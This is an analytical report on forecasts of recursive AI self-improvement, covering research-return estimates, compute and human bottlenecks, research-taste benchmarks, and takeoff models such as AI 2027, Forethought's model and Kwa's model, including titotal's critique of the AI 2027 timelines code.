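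The year and a half begins when AI can do all the research, not today. The calculation also assumes that r stays constant while software improves more than 350-fold, and that neither compute nor data limits the research. Chan and colleagues state these conditions and call the evidence preliminary, but "tenfold within about 1.5 years" is easier to remember than the conditions.

The value of λ deserves more suspicion than it has received. At 1.40, doubling the number of researchers would multiply the rate of progress by 2.6, even though crowding should make each researcher less productive. Ho and Whitfill call an exponent above 1 unrealistic. They explain that the data are too thin to estimate λ and β separately, and hope that the ratio is more reliable. But the speed of acceleration depends on the difference between the two exponents as well as their ratio.

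If r stays at about 1.4 and λ falls to 1, β must fall to about 0.72, and reaching the tenfold pace takes about 23 months. If λ is 0.6, it takes about 37 months, more than twice as long as in the published calculation.

Starting from today's pace, by contrast, makes the estimate cautious. If millions of AI researchers shortened the first doubling to two months, the 17 months would shrink to fewer than eight. But if fixed compute lowers r as much as in Ho and Whitfill's Cobb-Douglas case, progress might jump when AI takes over the research but would then slow down.

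## What could slow the loop

Even if r is above 1, the loop will slow if research depends on something that AI can't supply faster. The main candidates are compute for experiments, work that only people can do, training data and time. METR reported no clear bottleneck at Anthropic in October 2026, but the company's models were then improving at only about twice their old pace. A shortage that has little effect at that pace could have a large one if models were improving at ten times the old pace.

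### Experiments on a fixed number of chips

If an automated laboratory had a thousand times as many researchers on the same chips, each would have a thousandth of the compute for experiments. How much they could achieve depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, this time between compute and labour. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, work out the consequences:

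- If σ is above 1, enough thinking can make up for missing experiments, and progress accelerates whenever r is above 1.
- If σ is exactly 1, the case of the Cobb-Douglas function, r must be high enough to stay above 1 after the forecaster multiplies it by the exponent on labour.
- If σ is below 1, fixed compute puts a ceiling on research effort, however many AI researchers there are. Progress can then keep accelerating only if each discovery makes the next one easier. In that case human researchers could have set off an explosion without AI, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

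They estimated σ, which measures how easily compute and researchers can replace each other, from the compute and staff of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers over that period. When one input gets cheaper, companies use more of it relative to the other, and the shift is larger when the two are easier to substitute. Compute per employee rose steeply enough to give an estimate of 2.58, which means the two inputs are good substitutes.

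But the largest models also grew during those years. If a company can learn only from experiments close in size to its largest training runs, its progress depends on how many of those experiments it can run, and each one was getting more expensive even as computation got cheaper. Under that assumption, the extra compute went into larger experiments rather than more of them. When Whitfill and Wu allow for this, their estimate of σ falls to −0.10. A negative value makes no economic sense, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, the value for perfect complements. If σ is zero, a software intelligence explosion would fail for lack of compute. Better algorithms wouldn't solve the problem, because they increase the effective compute for experiments and for frontier runs by the same factor.

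The evidence for both estimates is thin. Whitfill and Wu had 27 yearly observations from four companies and no yearly figures for experiment compute. They assumed that it was always a third of training compute, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that only 10% of OpenAI's R&D compute that year went to final training runs and the other 90% to experiments. Assuming the wrong ratio would have little effect if the true ratio had stayed constant, but if it changed a lot over the decade, the estimate near zero could be badly wrong, as Whitfill and Wu acknowledge.

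Researchers can also avoid full-sized experiments by training a series of small models, fitting a curve to the results and extrapolating to a large one. If findings carry over from runs a thousandth of the frontier size, the same compute allows a thousand times as many useful experiments. This fixed gain raises the ceiling but doesn't remove it, because the number of experiments still doesn't grow with the AI workforce. To remove the ceiling, AI would have to keep getting better at extrapolating, so that each generation could learn from smaller runs than the last.

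Chan and colleagues conclude that the evidence on compute is mixed. They note that people can already extrapolate some results from very small runs, and they think more research could plausibly improve extrapolation. But small runs may provide little information about what works at ever larger scales.

AI researchers interviewed for *AI 2027* thought they would progress 40% more slowly with a tenth of the compute, according to Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025). In a Cobb-Douglas function, that implies an exponent on compute of about 0.22, roughly half of Greenblatt's 0.45.

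Forethought also considers a company that replaces each researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast. Labour rises 900-fold, but Forethought's central guess is that software progress becomes only 8 times as fast, with a range from 2 to 32. A Cobb-Douglas function gives 8 when the exponent on labour is about 0.3, the bottom of the range that Greenblatt finds plausible. Forethought therefore forecasts a large speed-up even after allowing for a severe compute shortage.

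In practice, the number of chips won't stay fixed either. Cunningham and colleagues cite growth of about 3.3-fold a year in the total stock, and better AI brings in revenue that pays for more chips. If companies use the new chips for experiments instead of ever-larger training runs, they can also run more near-frontier experiments.

### Choosing better experiments

A company can also get more from the same compute by choosing its experiments better. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured how well AI does this on eight unpublished research tasks, such as selecting training data or fine-tuning a model. The model being tested designs each experiment and interprets the result. A second AI system, the same one for every participant, writes and runs the code so that coding skill doesn't affect the comparison. Each attempt can use up to 40 hours on a single H100, a chip widely used in AI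 research.

Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts to do the same tasks under the same conditions, and used the best expert attempt on each task as the baseline. If a model needs 20 hours to reach a score that the expert reached in 40, its compute multiplier is 2.

Claude Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. Its attempts cost $282 on average, and the experts' attempts cost $9,123. The best models' multiplier doubled about every 14 months until December 2025 and has doubled about every three months since. If the models' skill carries over to a real laboratory, doubling the multiplier has the same effect as making every chip twice as fast.

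AI models have rapidly become quicker at reaching a good result, but the quality of their final results has not accelerated in the same way. Measured against the experts' results, it has doubled about every 15 months throughout.

There is weaker evidence that AI can replace some experiments with reasoning. When Jaffe and Sherburn made Opus 5.0 reason at length while it waited for results, it used compute about 1.4 times as efficiently but cost 53% more. The confidence interval for the efficiency gain includes no improvement.

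All eight tasks have a clear score that takes minutes to compute, which is rare in frontier research. Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring rule on four of them, and Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54. Four tasks are too few to rule out chance, and the comparison is unfair to the model because the experts had not faced the harder version. The models also checked their results less carefully than the strongest experts, who began by measuring how much results varied between identical runs and ignored any improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment.

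An AI system compared 540 of the models' final submissions with the published literature and found no new components. Most of the better submissions combined known methods. The experts' submissions contained no new components either, so the test can't show whether people are better at invention. Forty hours on one chip may be too little for anyone to invent a method.

Jaffe and Sherburn gave every participant a problem to solve, but researchers must also decide which problems are worth solving. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, come closer to testing that judgment. They showed models pairs of proposals for AI safety research and asked which proposal experienced researchers had preferred. The best model, Fable 5, agreed with the researchers on 60% of the 92 pairs, where guessing would give 50%. Baig and colleagues estimate that other researchers would agree on 77%.

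Newer models have not done better. Wang (2026) repeated the test in November (*GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE...*). Two newer models scored near chance, and GPT-6.2 Astra, which leads on many other benchmarks, scored below it. With so few pairs, each score is uncertain by about ten percentage points, so the ranking of the models is unreliable.

The human figure is less reliable than it looks. Researchers first scored the proposals alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Before the discussion, they agreed only 53% of the time. Baig and colleagues then kept the pairs of proposals on which researchers felt most confident and the scores differed most. A reader of *TASTE* objected that the models had no chance to discuss and revise their answers. The reply was that this is true, but that letting models reason for longer is a better way to give them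 more thought.

The two benchmarks give opposite impressions of AI's research judgement partly because they test different skills. An AI system that designs experiments sees each result and can correct its mistakes. When it judges a proposal, it must decide before there are any results, and its decision can only be checked against the opinions of people who often disagree. AI may therefore take over running research projects well before anyone trusts it to choose them.

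### The part that still needs people

A small share of work that AI can't do would limit how much faster research could get. Suppose people must still do the tasks that took a tenth of research time before AI, and every result needs each kind of work in fixed proportions. Even if AI did the rest instantly, the same staff could finish only ten times as much research, by spending all their time on those tasks. The table shows how much faster research becomes for different shares.

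| Share that only people can do | AI does the rest 10 times as fast | AI does the rest 100 times as fast | AI does the rest instantly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 10% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 5% | 6.9 | 17 | 20 |
| 1% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |

If people must do a fifth of the work, raising AI's speed on the rest from 10 to 100 times human speed increases the overall speed-up only from 3.6 to 4.8 times. Reducing the human share to a hundredth would increase it far more.

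The table assumes that tasks are perfect complements, which gives the lowest limit on the speed-up. If researchers can partly replace one task with another, the limit is h^(−1/(1−σ)), where h is the human-only share and σ is now the elasticity of substitution between tasks. With σ at 0.5, a human-only share of one tenth would cap the speed-up at 100 times instead of ten. If σ is 1 or higher, there is no cap.

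The human share will probably also shrink as AI improves. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models this by assuming that each 1% rise in the level of technology shrinks the human-only share by μ%. If μ is 0.5, a fourfold improvement in technology halves the share. For perfect complements, that would raise the cap from 10 to 20. The loop can keep accelerating if AI takes over the remaining tasks quickly enough. The model deliberately leaves out shortages of experiment compute, so it can't show what happens when both limits apply.

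Chan and colleagues cite a theoretical result that if companies automate both software and hardware research fast enough, an explosion is possible even if some tasks resist automation. They add that there are no data on which tasks will resist automation or how much those tasks would slow research.

The same arithmetic applies to the parts of an AI system. Cunningham and colleagues consider a system that depends on two processes, only one of which AI helps to improve. If each initially uses one unit of compute and AI makes the first ten times as efficient, the total falls from 2 units to 1.1, but further gains in the first process can never bring it below 1. Overall efficiency can at most double, so AI produces what they call a growth spurt, and progress then stalls unless AI starts to improve the second process too.

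Some researchers expect AI to help most where checking a result takes little time and compute, such as making a finished model run faster, and least where checking takes a lot of both, such as designing a new architecture. Some of the easy gains are also limited. Code that already uses a chip at 50% of its capacity can at most double in speed. A forecaster therefore needs to know which parts of the work produced a rapid acceleration before assuming it will continue.

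In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but argue that the pace of its effects will depend more on human and organisational change than on capability. They take the automation of AI research seriously without assuming that it will lead to superintelligence. They also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones.

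*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on ordinary office tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch AI sets for its employees, including the two models with the highest scores on its capabilities index.

But Kapoor and colleagues mainly describe AI's effects on society. A hospital or ministry may take years to change its procedures, while an AI company takes weeks. AI companies know their own work well, most of it is digital, and automating it first gives them an advantage over competitors, as Chan and colleagues point out. Organisational limits are therefore likely to slow the loop less than they slow the spread of its results.

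People could still choose to slow the loop. Forethought assumes that after full automation nobody pauses to understand what the AI systems have built, check that it is safe or assess the legal risks. If a company insisted on such checks, or a government required them, some of the work would return to people, and the limits in the table would apply again.

### Data and tasks that a computer can check

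Companies trained earlier models mostly on internet text and expert demonstrations. Chan and colleagues report that, after 2028, the supply of internet data is on course to grow too slowly to support even the current pace of progress. Experts may also struggle to demonstrate tasks to a system that is already better at them.

In mathematics and coding, models can now learn from their own attempts through reinforcement learning, because a computer can check the results. Much of AI research offers this kind of feedback. An AI agent can change a training method, measure the result and keep the change if it helps. In biology, by contrast, feedback may depend on laboratory experiments that are slow, noisy or expensive. Feedback is scarcest for open-ended decisions, such as which research direction to pursue.

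A shortage of data might limit what the loop produces without stopping it. Cunningham and colleagues separate the "narrow" capabilities that help to improve algorithms from the "broad" ones that raise economic output, and the loop needs only the narrow ones. AI could get better at AI research at an accelerating rate while becoming more useful in most other work only slowly. Ord likewise doubts that current methods, even with unlimited compute, would succeed in fields that lack a clear way to rate an answer. If so, a model's mediocre performance at office work would be weak evidence about whether AI research is accelerating, and AI research could accelerate without bringing rapid progress in medicine.

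Companies may be able to create the data they lack. Every experiment they run can produce a record of what a researcher tried and what happened, and models could be trained on these records to predict results. Jaffe and Sherburn tested this ability by asking models to forecast the scores of 1,173 experiments. The models have closed about half the gap between the accuracy of a naive guess (that the score will match the previous one) and the best accuracy that random variation allows. At the current rate, they would close 90% of the gap around October 2030. This progress is slow compared with the three-month doubling in efficiency, but companies may not yet train their models directly for this kind of judgement.

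### The time one turn takes

A better model can't help with research until someone has built it. Chan and colleagues note that the largest training runs can take three months or more, and adding researchers doesn't speed up a run already under way. This sets a minimum for the generation time, the time one turn of the loop takes.

Ord argues that most models of the loop miss this limit because they use continuous equations, in which every improvement starts helping with research immediately. Under the equation dA/dt = A², where A is the AI's capability and starts at 1, capability reaches infinity after one unit of time. If each turn of the loop instead takes one unit of time and adds A² at the end, capability goes from 1 to 2, then to 6, 42 and 1,806. It still grows faster than any exponential, but it is finite after any number of turns.

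If each turn of the loop takes a fixed amount of time, growth cannot follow a vertical asymptote, meaning it cannot reach infinity at a particular date, however large the gain from each turn. Only a finite number of turns can happen before that date, and each adds a finite amount.

Progress reaches an asymptote only if the turns of the loop shorten fast enough for infinitely many to fit into a finite period. Ray Solomonoff, an early AI researcher, described such a case in 1985. If AIs doing research double the speed of computers in two years and then run twice as fast, the next doubling takes one year, the next six months, and so on, so infinitely many doublings fit into four years. But if the turns took 1 year, then 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4 of a year, and so on, each would still be shorter than the last, but their total would grow without limit and there would be no asymptote.

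A shrinking doubling time is not enough to conclude that capability is growing towards a vertical asymptote. The doubling time can also shrink because each turn of the loop brings more doublings than the last, even if every turn takes equally long. Ord gives the example of a capability measure whose monthly growth rises from 10% to 20% and then 30%. If the pattern continued, the measure would stay finite at every date, though many forecasters would take it for growth towards an asymptote.

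Growth that is faster than exponential but has no asymptote is a class of its own, and the standard equations leave it out. If the rate of progress is A raised to a fixed power, growth heads for an asymptote whenever that power is above 1, even at 1.001. Ord shows what lies in between with the equation

dA/dt = A log A

The growth rate is log A, which keeps rising as A rises, so growth is faster than exponential. But dividing the equation by A shows that log A grows in proportion to itself, which makes log A an ordinary exponential. Starting from A₀, the solution is

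A(t) = A₀^(e^t)

If log A doubles every year and A starts at 10, then A is 100 after one year, 10,000 after two and 100 million after three, but it never becomes infinite.

This equation fits the earlier example of a workforce in which each AI researcher's contribution grows with the logarithm of the number of AI researchers. In continuous models it is a narrow special case, and slight diminishing returns would slow growth below this rate. In models with a minimum generation time, the same class of growth is the normal result whenever the gain per turn rises more than proportionally with A.

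A minimum generation time would greatly change forecasts based on r alone. In the earlier example with r at 1.9, software doubled 18 times in 33 months, and the last doubling took about a week. After about a year and a half, the doublings become shorter than a three-month training run. If every generation took at least three months and brought one doubling, software would have doubled only about nine times by month 33. It would be about 500 times as good as at the start, instead of more than 250,000 times.

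Companies can shorten each turn of the loop by continuing to improve the same model after its main training run, as Chan and colleagues suggest, or by using more efficient training to reach a given capability sooner. A company that uses an efficiency gain to shorten training can't also use that gain to train a more capable model. Cutting a three-month run to one month on the same chips takes a threefold gain in efficiency, or about seven months of progress at the sixfold yearly rate in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. Forethought's broad conclusions did not change when it simulated a loop that uses part of its progress to make training faster.

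An AI system can already complete some turns of the loop in seconds by rewriting its scaffold, the software that connects a model to its tools. But Ord expects the gains from such changes to run out quickly if the model itself stays the same. Improving pretraining takes months, and developing a new generation of chipmaking machines can take decades.

Ord finds it plausible that progress would accelerate while AI shortens the generation time to machine speed, then continue exponentially at a much faster rate, and finally level off as AI approaches some upper limit. Even a steady tenfold pace could still be dangerous, since it would bring a decade of progress every year. Ord suggests governments could require companies to report their generation times, especially for pretraining and for reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers.

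## Models that simulate the loop

Forecasters combine estimates of r, the compute shortage and the generation time in a simulation, because each changes the effect of the others and none can give a date by itself. They start with values such as the level of today's software, the number of researchers and the supply of compute, and write a rule that turns these values into a rate of progress. The computer uses the rule to calculate the progress made in a short period, adds it to the software level, and calculates how much more research the improved AI can do in the next period. It repeats this until the AI reaches a chosen level of ability.

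Nobody knows the right inputs, so forecasters usually give each one a range and run the simulation many times with values drawn from those ranges. If a fifth of the runs reach some milestone within a year, the forecasters report a 20% probability. That figure reflects their uncertainty about the inputs but doesn't account for the possibility that the simulation's rule is wrong.

### Human years divided by multipliers

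The takeoff forecast that Kokotajlo and Lifland published with the scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025 uses a simple rule. They estimated how long people would need to get from one level of AI ability to the next without help from AI or an increase in training compute, then divided that time by a progress multiplier, which covers only software progress.

The forecast starts from a superhuman coder, an AI that codes 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer and runs in 30 times as many copies as the company has researchers. A superhuman AI researcher does the same for all research work. A superintelligent AI researcher exceeds the company's best researcher by twice the gap between the best and the median researcher. Artificial superintelligence has a similar lead over the best people at every cognitive task.

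Kokotajlo and Lifland guessed that people would need four years to turn a superhuman coder into a superhuman AI researcher. At a multiplier of 5, which they assigned to the superhuman coder, four years of human progress takes 9.6 months. At 25, their figure for the superhuman researcher, it takes 1.9 months. In the simulation the multiplier rises exponentially from one value to the other during the step, so the answer lies in between:

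months = 12 × Y × (1/m₀ − 1/m₁) / ln(m₁/m₀)

Here Y is the number of human years, and m₀ and m₁ are the multipliers at the start and end of the step. Their median inputs give:

| Step | Human years | Multiplier at start and end | Months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder to superhuman AI researcher | 4 | 5 to 25 | 4.8 |
| Superhuman to superintelligent AI researcher | 19 | 25 to 250 | 3.6 |
| Superintelligent AI researcher to artificial superintelligence | 95 | 250 to 2,000 | 1.9 |

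In the calculation, 118 years of human research take a little over ten months. The simulated medians for the last two steps almost match those in the table. The median for the first step is slightly shorter, at 0.3 years, mainly because Kokotajlo and Lifland gave a 15% chance that the first superhuman coder would already be a superhuman researcher.

The 19 years come from an assumption about diminishing returns. Kokotajlo and Lifland assumed that an AI equal to the company's median researcher would take ten years of research at the 2025 pace, and that people would need another five to match the best researcher. Total effort would then have grown by half, from 10 years to 15. The next step is twice as large, so total effort has to grow by half two more times, from 15 years to about 34, an increase of 19 years. If matching the best researcher took ten years instead of five, the next step would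 take 60 years.

The 80% interval for the last step runs from 2.4 to a million human years. If a superhuman coder arrives in March 2027, the median date for superintelligence is April 2028, but the 80% interval runs from June 2027 to after 2100. Even these intervals are too narrow, because every run used the same multipliers.

Those multipliers rest on little evidence. One method for estimating the 25 relies on a poll of six AI safety researchers, who said how much having only a tenth of their compute would slow them down. The step from 25 to 250 draws on estimates by eight friends, all current or former employees of OpenAI or Google DeepMind, of how much faster their company would move if everyone were as good as its best researcher. Kokotajlo and Lifland reached the 5 by listing the ways fast coders would save compute and multiplying the gains. When they extended the same list to the superhuman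 researcher, they got 417, which they rejected because it felt too high. If the method is that far off for the superhuman researcher, it's hard to have much confidence in its estimate for fast coders.

They also asked professional forecasters from FutureSearch. The forecasters' median estimate for the time from superhuman to superintelligent AI researcher was a year, about three times Kokotajlo and Lifland's.

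### A model that samples the speed-up

Davidson and Houlden built a model for Forethought in August 2025 that avoids guessing how many years people would need to reach superintelligence. It begins when a company has fully automated its AI research, holds compute fixed, and measures the result in years of progress at the recent pace. Three inputs matter most:

- The initial speed-up in software progress ranges from 2 to 32 times, with a median of 8.
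- The returns to research effort range from 0.4 to 3.6, with a median of 1.2. This is the r of the growth equation after a reduction for fixed experiment compute.
- The room for improvement ranges from a million-fold gain in software efficiency to a gain of 10^16.

Each range gives equal weight to equal ratios, so the initial speed-up is as likely to fall between 2 and 4 as between 16 and 32. The rule for the length of each doubling is

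next doubling time = last doubling time × 2^(p(1/r − 1))

where p is the gain from adding AI researchers while compute stays the same. Davidson and Houlden lower r by a fixed amount at each doubling, so that it reaches zero when the software can't improve any further. Suppose r starts at 1.2 and software can improve ten-billion-fold, which is about 33 doublings. r then drops below 1 after only five or six doublings, so progress accelerates briefly and then begins to slow.

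The model gives these probabilities:

| Progress at the recent pace | Within one year | Within four months |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years | about 60% | about 40% |
| At least 10 years | about 20% | about 10% |

The feedback loop contributes surprisingly little to the one-year results. Davidson and Houlden assume that software has supplied half of recent progress, so three years of overall progress requires six years of software progress. A steady sixfold speed-up would deliver that in a year. They assume a 60% chance that the initial speed-up is above 6 and a 17% chance that it is above 20, the speed needed for ten years of overall progress in one year. These probabilities almost match the model's results, which suggests that runs in which progress accelerates roughly offset those in which it slows.

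Feedback matters more over four months. Three years of overall progress in that time requires an average speed-up of 18. Only 21% of the range of starting speed-ups is above 18, but 40% of the runs make that much progress. Ten years of progress in four months requires a speed-up of 60. No run starts that high, so the 10% that make ten years of progress must accelerate.

Davidson and Houlden estimate a roughly 20% chance that progress would be faster than in *AI 2027*'s median forecast. The forecasts differ largely because they use different values of r, which Kokotajlo and Lifland put at about 4. Both forecasts allow for new abilities as well as gains in efficiency, but Kokotajlo and Lifland consider Forethought's allowance too small, because the old methods might not have reached some of those abilities with any amount of compute. Forethought calls its model a back-of-the-envelope calculation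 and has little confidence in the exact numbers.

### The dispute over the timelines code

Both of those models begin after AI has automated at least coding. A separate model published with *AI 2027* estimated when a superhuman coder would arrive. Its simpler version extended METR's trend in time horizons to find when AI could do tasks of the length the forecasters thought a superhuman coder would need to handle. It then moved that date earlier to account for AI speeding up its own development.

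In June 2025 a physicist who writes under the name titotal published a long criticism of the code. Much of it concerned a curve that the forecasters weighted at about 45%. On this curve, each doubling of the time horizon takes 10% less time than the last, so if the first takes 4.5 months, infinitely many doublings take 45 months in total. The time horizon therefore becomes infinite on the same date whether it starts at 15 minutes or 15 nanoseconds, and how capable AI is today has almost no effect on the forecast.

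To show how little the data constrained the choice of curve, titotal fitted this type and another to METR's results. Both matched the past results about equally well, but one gave an infinite time horizon by 2030 and the other a horizon of a few months.

The code also had a bug in how it increased the progress multiplier between the present and the arrival of a superhuman coder. When titotal ran the model backwards, it implied that AI progress was about 66% faster in 2025 than in 2022, although one of the forecasters thought AI had sped up algorithmic progress by only 3–30%. In the write-up of the more complex version of the model, the forecasters fitted a curve to results on RE-Bench, a benchmark of AI research tasks, but the code used dates they had entered by hand.

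In *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* (December 2025), the forecasters accepted that the bug was real and that fixing it delayed the median by about nine months. They paid titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, $500 each, addressed all the problems the two had found, and added a few improvements of their own. These changes to the model moved Lifland's median for the time-horizon version from August 2027 to November 2029, and lowered the probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 from about 55% to about 30%.

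They kept the accelerating curve and now think they should have given it more weight. An AI that outperforms people at tasks of every length would have an infinite time horizon, so if such an AI is possible, the curve must shoot upwards at some point. They also argue that going from 1,000-year to 2,000-year tasks takes fewer new skills than going from one-minute to two-minute tasks.

These arguments support a trend that eventually steepens, but they don't show that it steepens before AI can automate coding, or that 10% is the right amount. The forecast date depends on both the timing and the amount of steepening.

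titotal and the forecasters also disagreed about what such models are for. titotal advised people not to base major decisions on a model without strong theory or tests against data, and to choose plans that hold up under extreme uncertainty. The forecasters agreed about robust plans but replied that people have to make decisions anyway. They argued that someone who starts law school is implicitly betting that lawyers will be useful for several more years, and that the alternative to modelling is "vibes". This is a fair defence of publishing a rough model, but corrections moved the median by more than two years, so readers could conclude from it only that 2027 was possible, not that it was the year to expect.

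### Calculating the multiplier

At the end of December 2025 the AI Futures Project released the AI Futures Model, which covers the whole period from the present to superintelligence. It calculates progress multipliers instead of assigning one to each milestone. In the model, AI first automates a growing share of coding, which lets the company run experiments sooner, but the gain shrinks as experiment compute becomes the limit. AI also improves at "research taste", the skill of choosing experiments and learning from them. Coding, research taste, compute and human staff together determine how quickly software improves at each moment.

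The first milestone is the Automated Coder, an AI so useful that a company would rather lose all its human programmers than stop using AI for coding. With Lifland's median inputs, the old model had put the slightly more demanding superhuman coder in January 2027 with the accelerating curve, or September 2028 without it. The new model put it in December 2031. The AI Futures Project broke down the five-year difference from the earlier date:

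| Change to the model | Delay |
|---|---|
| Smaller effect of AI help before coding is fully automated | about 2 years |
| Slower growth in compute and staff | about 1 year |
| Experiment compute as an input to research | about 1 year |
| New estimates, mostly of the time-horizon trend | about 1 year |

The two-year delay results from correcting a mistake that is easy to make with a fixed multiplier. In the old model, if AI permanently doubled research output, software permanently improved twice as fast, even though ideas get harder to find. The model's speed-up from AI systems less capable than a superhuman coder was also too high, partly because of the bug that titotal found.

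The new model also makes a very fast takeoff less likely. In the old model, each doubling of the multiplier took about 30% less time than the one before. In the new model's median run, each doubling would take 20% longer than the last if only research taste were improving. Doublings get shorter in 38% of runs. Whether progress speeds up or slows down after automation therefore depends largely on how quickly AI gets better at choosing experiments, which existing tests measure poorly.

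In April 2026 the forecasts moved earlier again. Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder went from late 2029 to mid-2028 and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030, according to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). Part of the change came from METR's revised measurements, which showed a steeper trend, and from new models that kept up with it. Kokotajlo also made a judgement call. He was impressed by Claude Opus 4.6 and lowered the time horizon that an Automated Coder would need, at an 80% success rate, from three years to one.

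By August the forecasters wanted to depend less on time horizons, so *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) added two other ways to estimate when AI would automate coding, one based on revenue and the other on the coding speed-up. The simplest version of the speed-up method tracks the speed-up minus one, which is zero when AI gives no help. Kokotajlo estimated that the current speed-up was 2, expected the speed-up minus one to double every five months, and thought an Automated Coder would need a speed-up of 20. On those estimates, the speed-up minus one has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the Automated Coder would arrive in May 2028.

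Readers can easily check this calculation and change its inputs. If the excess doubles every 3.6 months, as Anthropic's staff surveys suggested, the date is November 2027. If the current speed-up is only 1.2, near the top of the range in METR's second developer trial, the date is May 2029. All three of the forecasters' methods gave similar dates, and Kokotajlo took this as some reason for more confidence. But the same people chose the inputs for all three, and Lifland and colleagues acknowledge that they may have been subconsciously drawn to values that confirmed their views.

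The August version also simulates the leading company's training runs, so a software improvement no longer helps until the company has trained a model with it. This sets a minimum time between model generations, which made the forecast takeoff somewhat slower.

### A model with eight parameters

The AI Futures Model has 33 parameters, and some of them have a huge effect. Kwa found that the one controlling whether time-horizon doublings get easier could move the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. That supports titotal's complaint about the earlier curve. In February 2026 Kwa published a model without time horizons in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*. It has eight parameters and two equations:

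dS/dt = (L / (1 − f))^α × C^ζ × S^(1−β)

f = 1 / (1 + (E / (C × S))^v)

S is the level of software, L the number of human researchers, C the amount of compute, and f the share of AI research tasks that AI can do. The equation for dS/dt is the earlier growth equation with compute added and labour adjusted for automation. Kwa assumes that AI finishes its share of the tasks so quickly that only human work limits the pace of research. People then concentrate on the remaining tasks, so researcher uplift is 2 if AI does half of all research tasks and 100 if it does 99%. The exponent α sets the gains from more labour, and ζ sets the gains from more compute.

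The other equation gives f, the share of tasks that AI can do. This share depends on effective compute, C × S. AI can do half the tasks when effective compute reaches E, and v determines how quickly the share rises after that. Better software therefore raises f, which frees people for the remaining tasks and so improves the software further.

Kwa assumed that AI could do between 25% and 50% of the tasks in January 2026. At the midpoints of this range and the 1.5 to 4.2 range for 1/v, effective compute has to grow about two-million-fold before AI can do 99% of the tasks. Kwa also assumed that software was improving fivefold a year and compute was growing 2.6-fold, so effective compute was growing 13-fold a year. At that rate, without any feedback, the two-million-fold increase would take 5.7 years, until autumn 2031.

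The full simulation gives a median of 2032 (Kwa's write-up gives both mid-2032 and late 2032). Feedback therefore does not bring the date forward overall. AI help speeds up software research, but this roughly offsets the growing difficulty of finding ideas and the slower growth in staff and compute that Kwa assumes after 2029. In Kwa's tests, the date depended mostly on β, which is how fast ideas get harder to find, and v, which is how much automation each improvement brings.

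Kwa is deliberately cautious in assuming that AI never automates the last task, that one task can't substitute for another, and that AI never develops better research taste than people. Even so, most runs of the model reach 300 to 3,000 times the research output by 2035. Kwa concludes that any reasonable model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress stalls or people deliberately slow it. But this claim can't be checked in the usual way, by running the model on past years, because AI did so little of the research before 2025 that the effect the model describes was almost absent.

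### Comparing the predictions with events

In Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025), in *AI 2027*, the fictional leading company makes software progress 1.5 times as fast in early 2026 as it would without AI. Few published estimates for 2026 measure the same thing. They can be converted using Greenblatt's preferred numbers, in which software progress rises with the 0.55 power of researcher uplift and software supplies two-thirds of all progress:

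| Estimate | Original quantity | Software progress multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027*, for early 2026 | Software progress, 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Greenblatt, spring 2026 | Researcher uplift, 1.55 | 1.3 |
| Kwa, spring 2026 | Researcher uplift, 2.5 | 1.7 |
| METR's central figures, October 2026 | All progress, 1.7 | 2 |

The scenario's figure falls between the two estimates for the spring. It was a good prediction for something nobody had yet measured, though the estimates are too rough to show whether it was slightly high or low. Without the conversion, METR's 1.7 for October would look barely higher than the 1.5 predicted for early 2026.

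Kwa's simple model forecasts researcher uplift directly, so it can also be compared with later estimates. Its midpoints imply an uplift of about 2.2 by October 2026, while METR's central figures and Greenblatt's formula imply about 3.5. Kwa's ranges allowed an uplift of 3.5, but only if automation was faster than at the midpoints.

The forecasters have also graded their own scenario. In February 2026, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the predicted pace. The forecasters raised this estimate to about 75% in July and gave a range of 70–90% in August. These averages combine measures as different as revenue and benchmark scores. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion, while the best score on SWE-bench Verified in mid-2025 was 74.5%, below the predicted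 85%. A company can sell more than expected while its models improve more slowly than expected, so the average is weak evidence about the feedback loop.

The speed-up from AI, which matters most for the loop, was behind schedule in that assessment, mainly because the forecasters had lowered their estimate of how large it had been in early 2025. By the end of that year, they thought AI was helping about as much as they had originally believed it was helping at the start of the scenario.

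Time horizons were either on schedule or well behind, depending on the prediction used. They grew at 1.04 times the pace of a typical run of the April 2025 model in which AI advances as fast as in the scenario. But they grew at only 0.66 times the pace of the curve in the forecast's best-known chart, which the forecasters had published and shared. As titotal had pointed out, that curve did not come from the model, so readers who judged the forecast by it were not testing the model's output.

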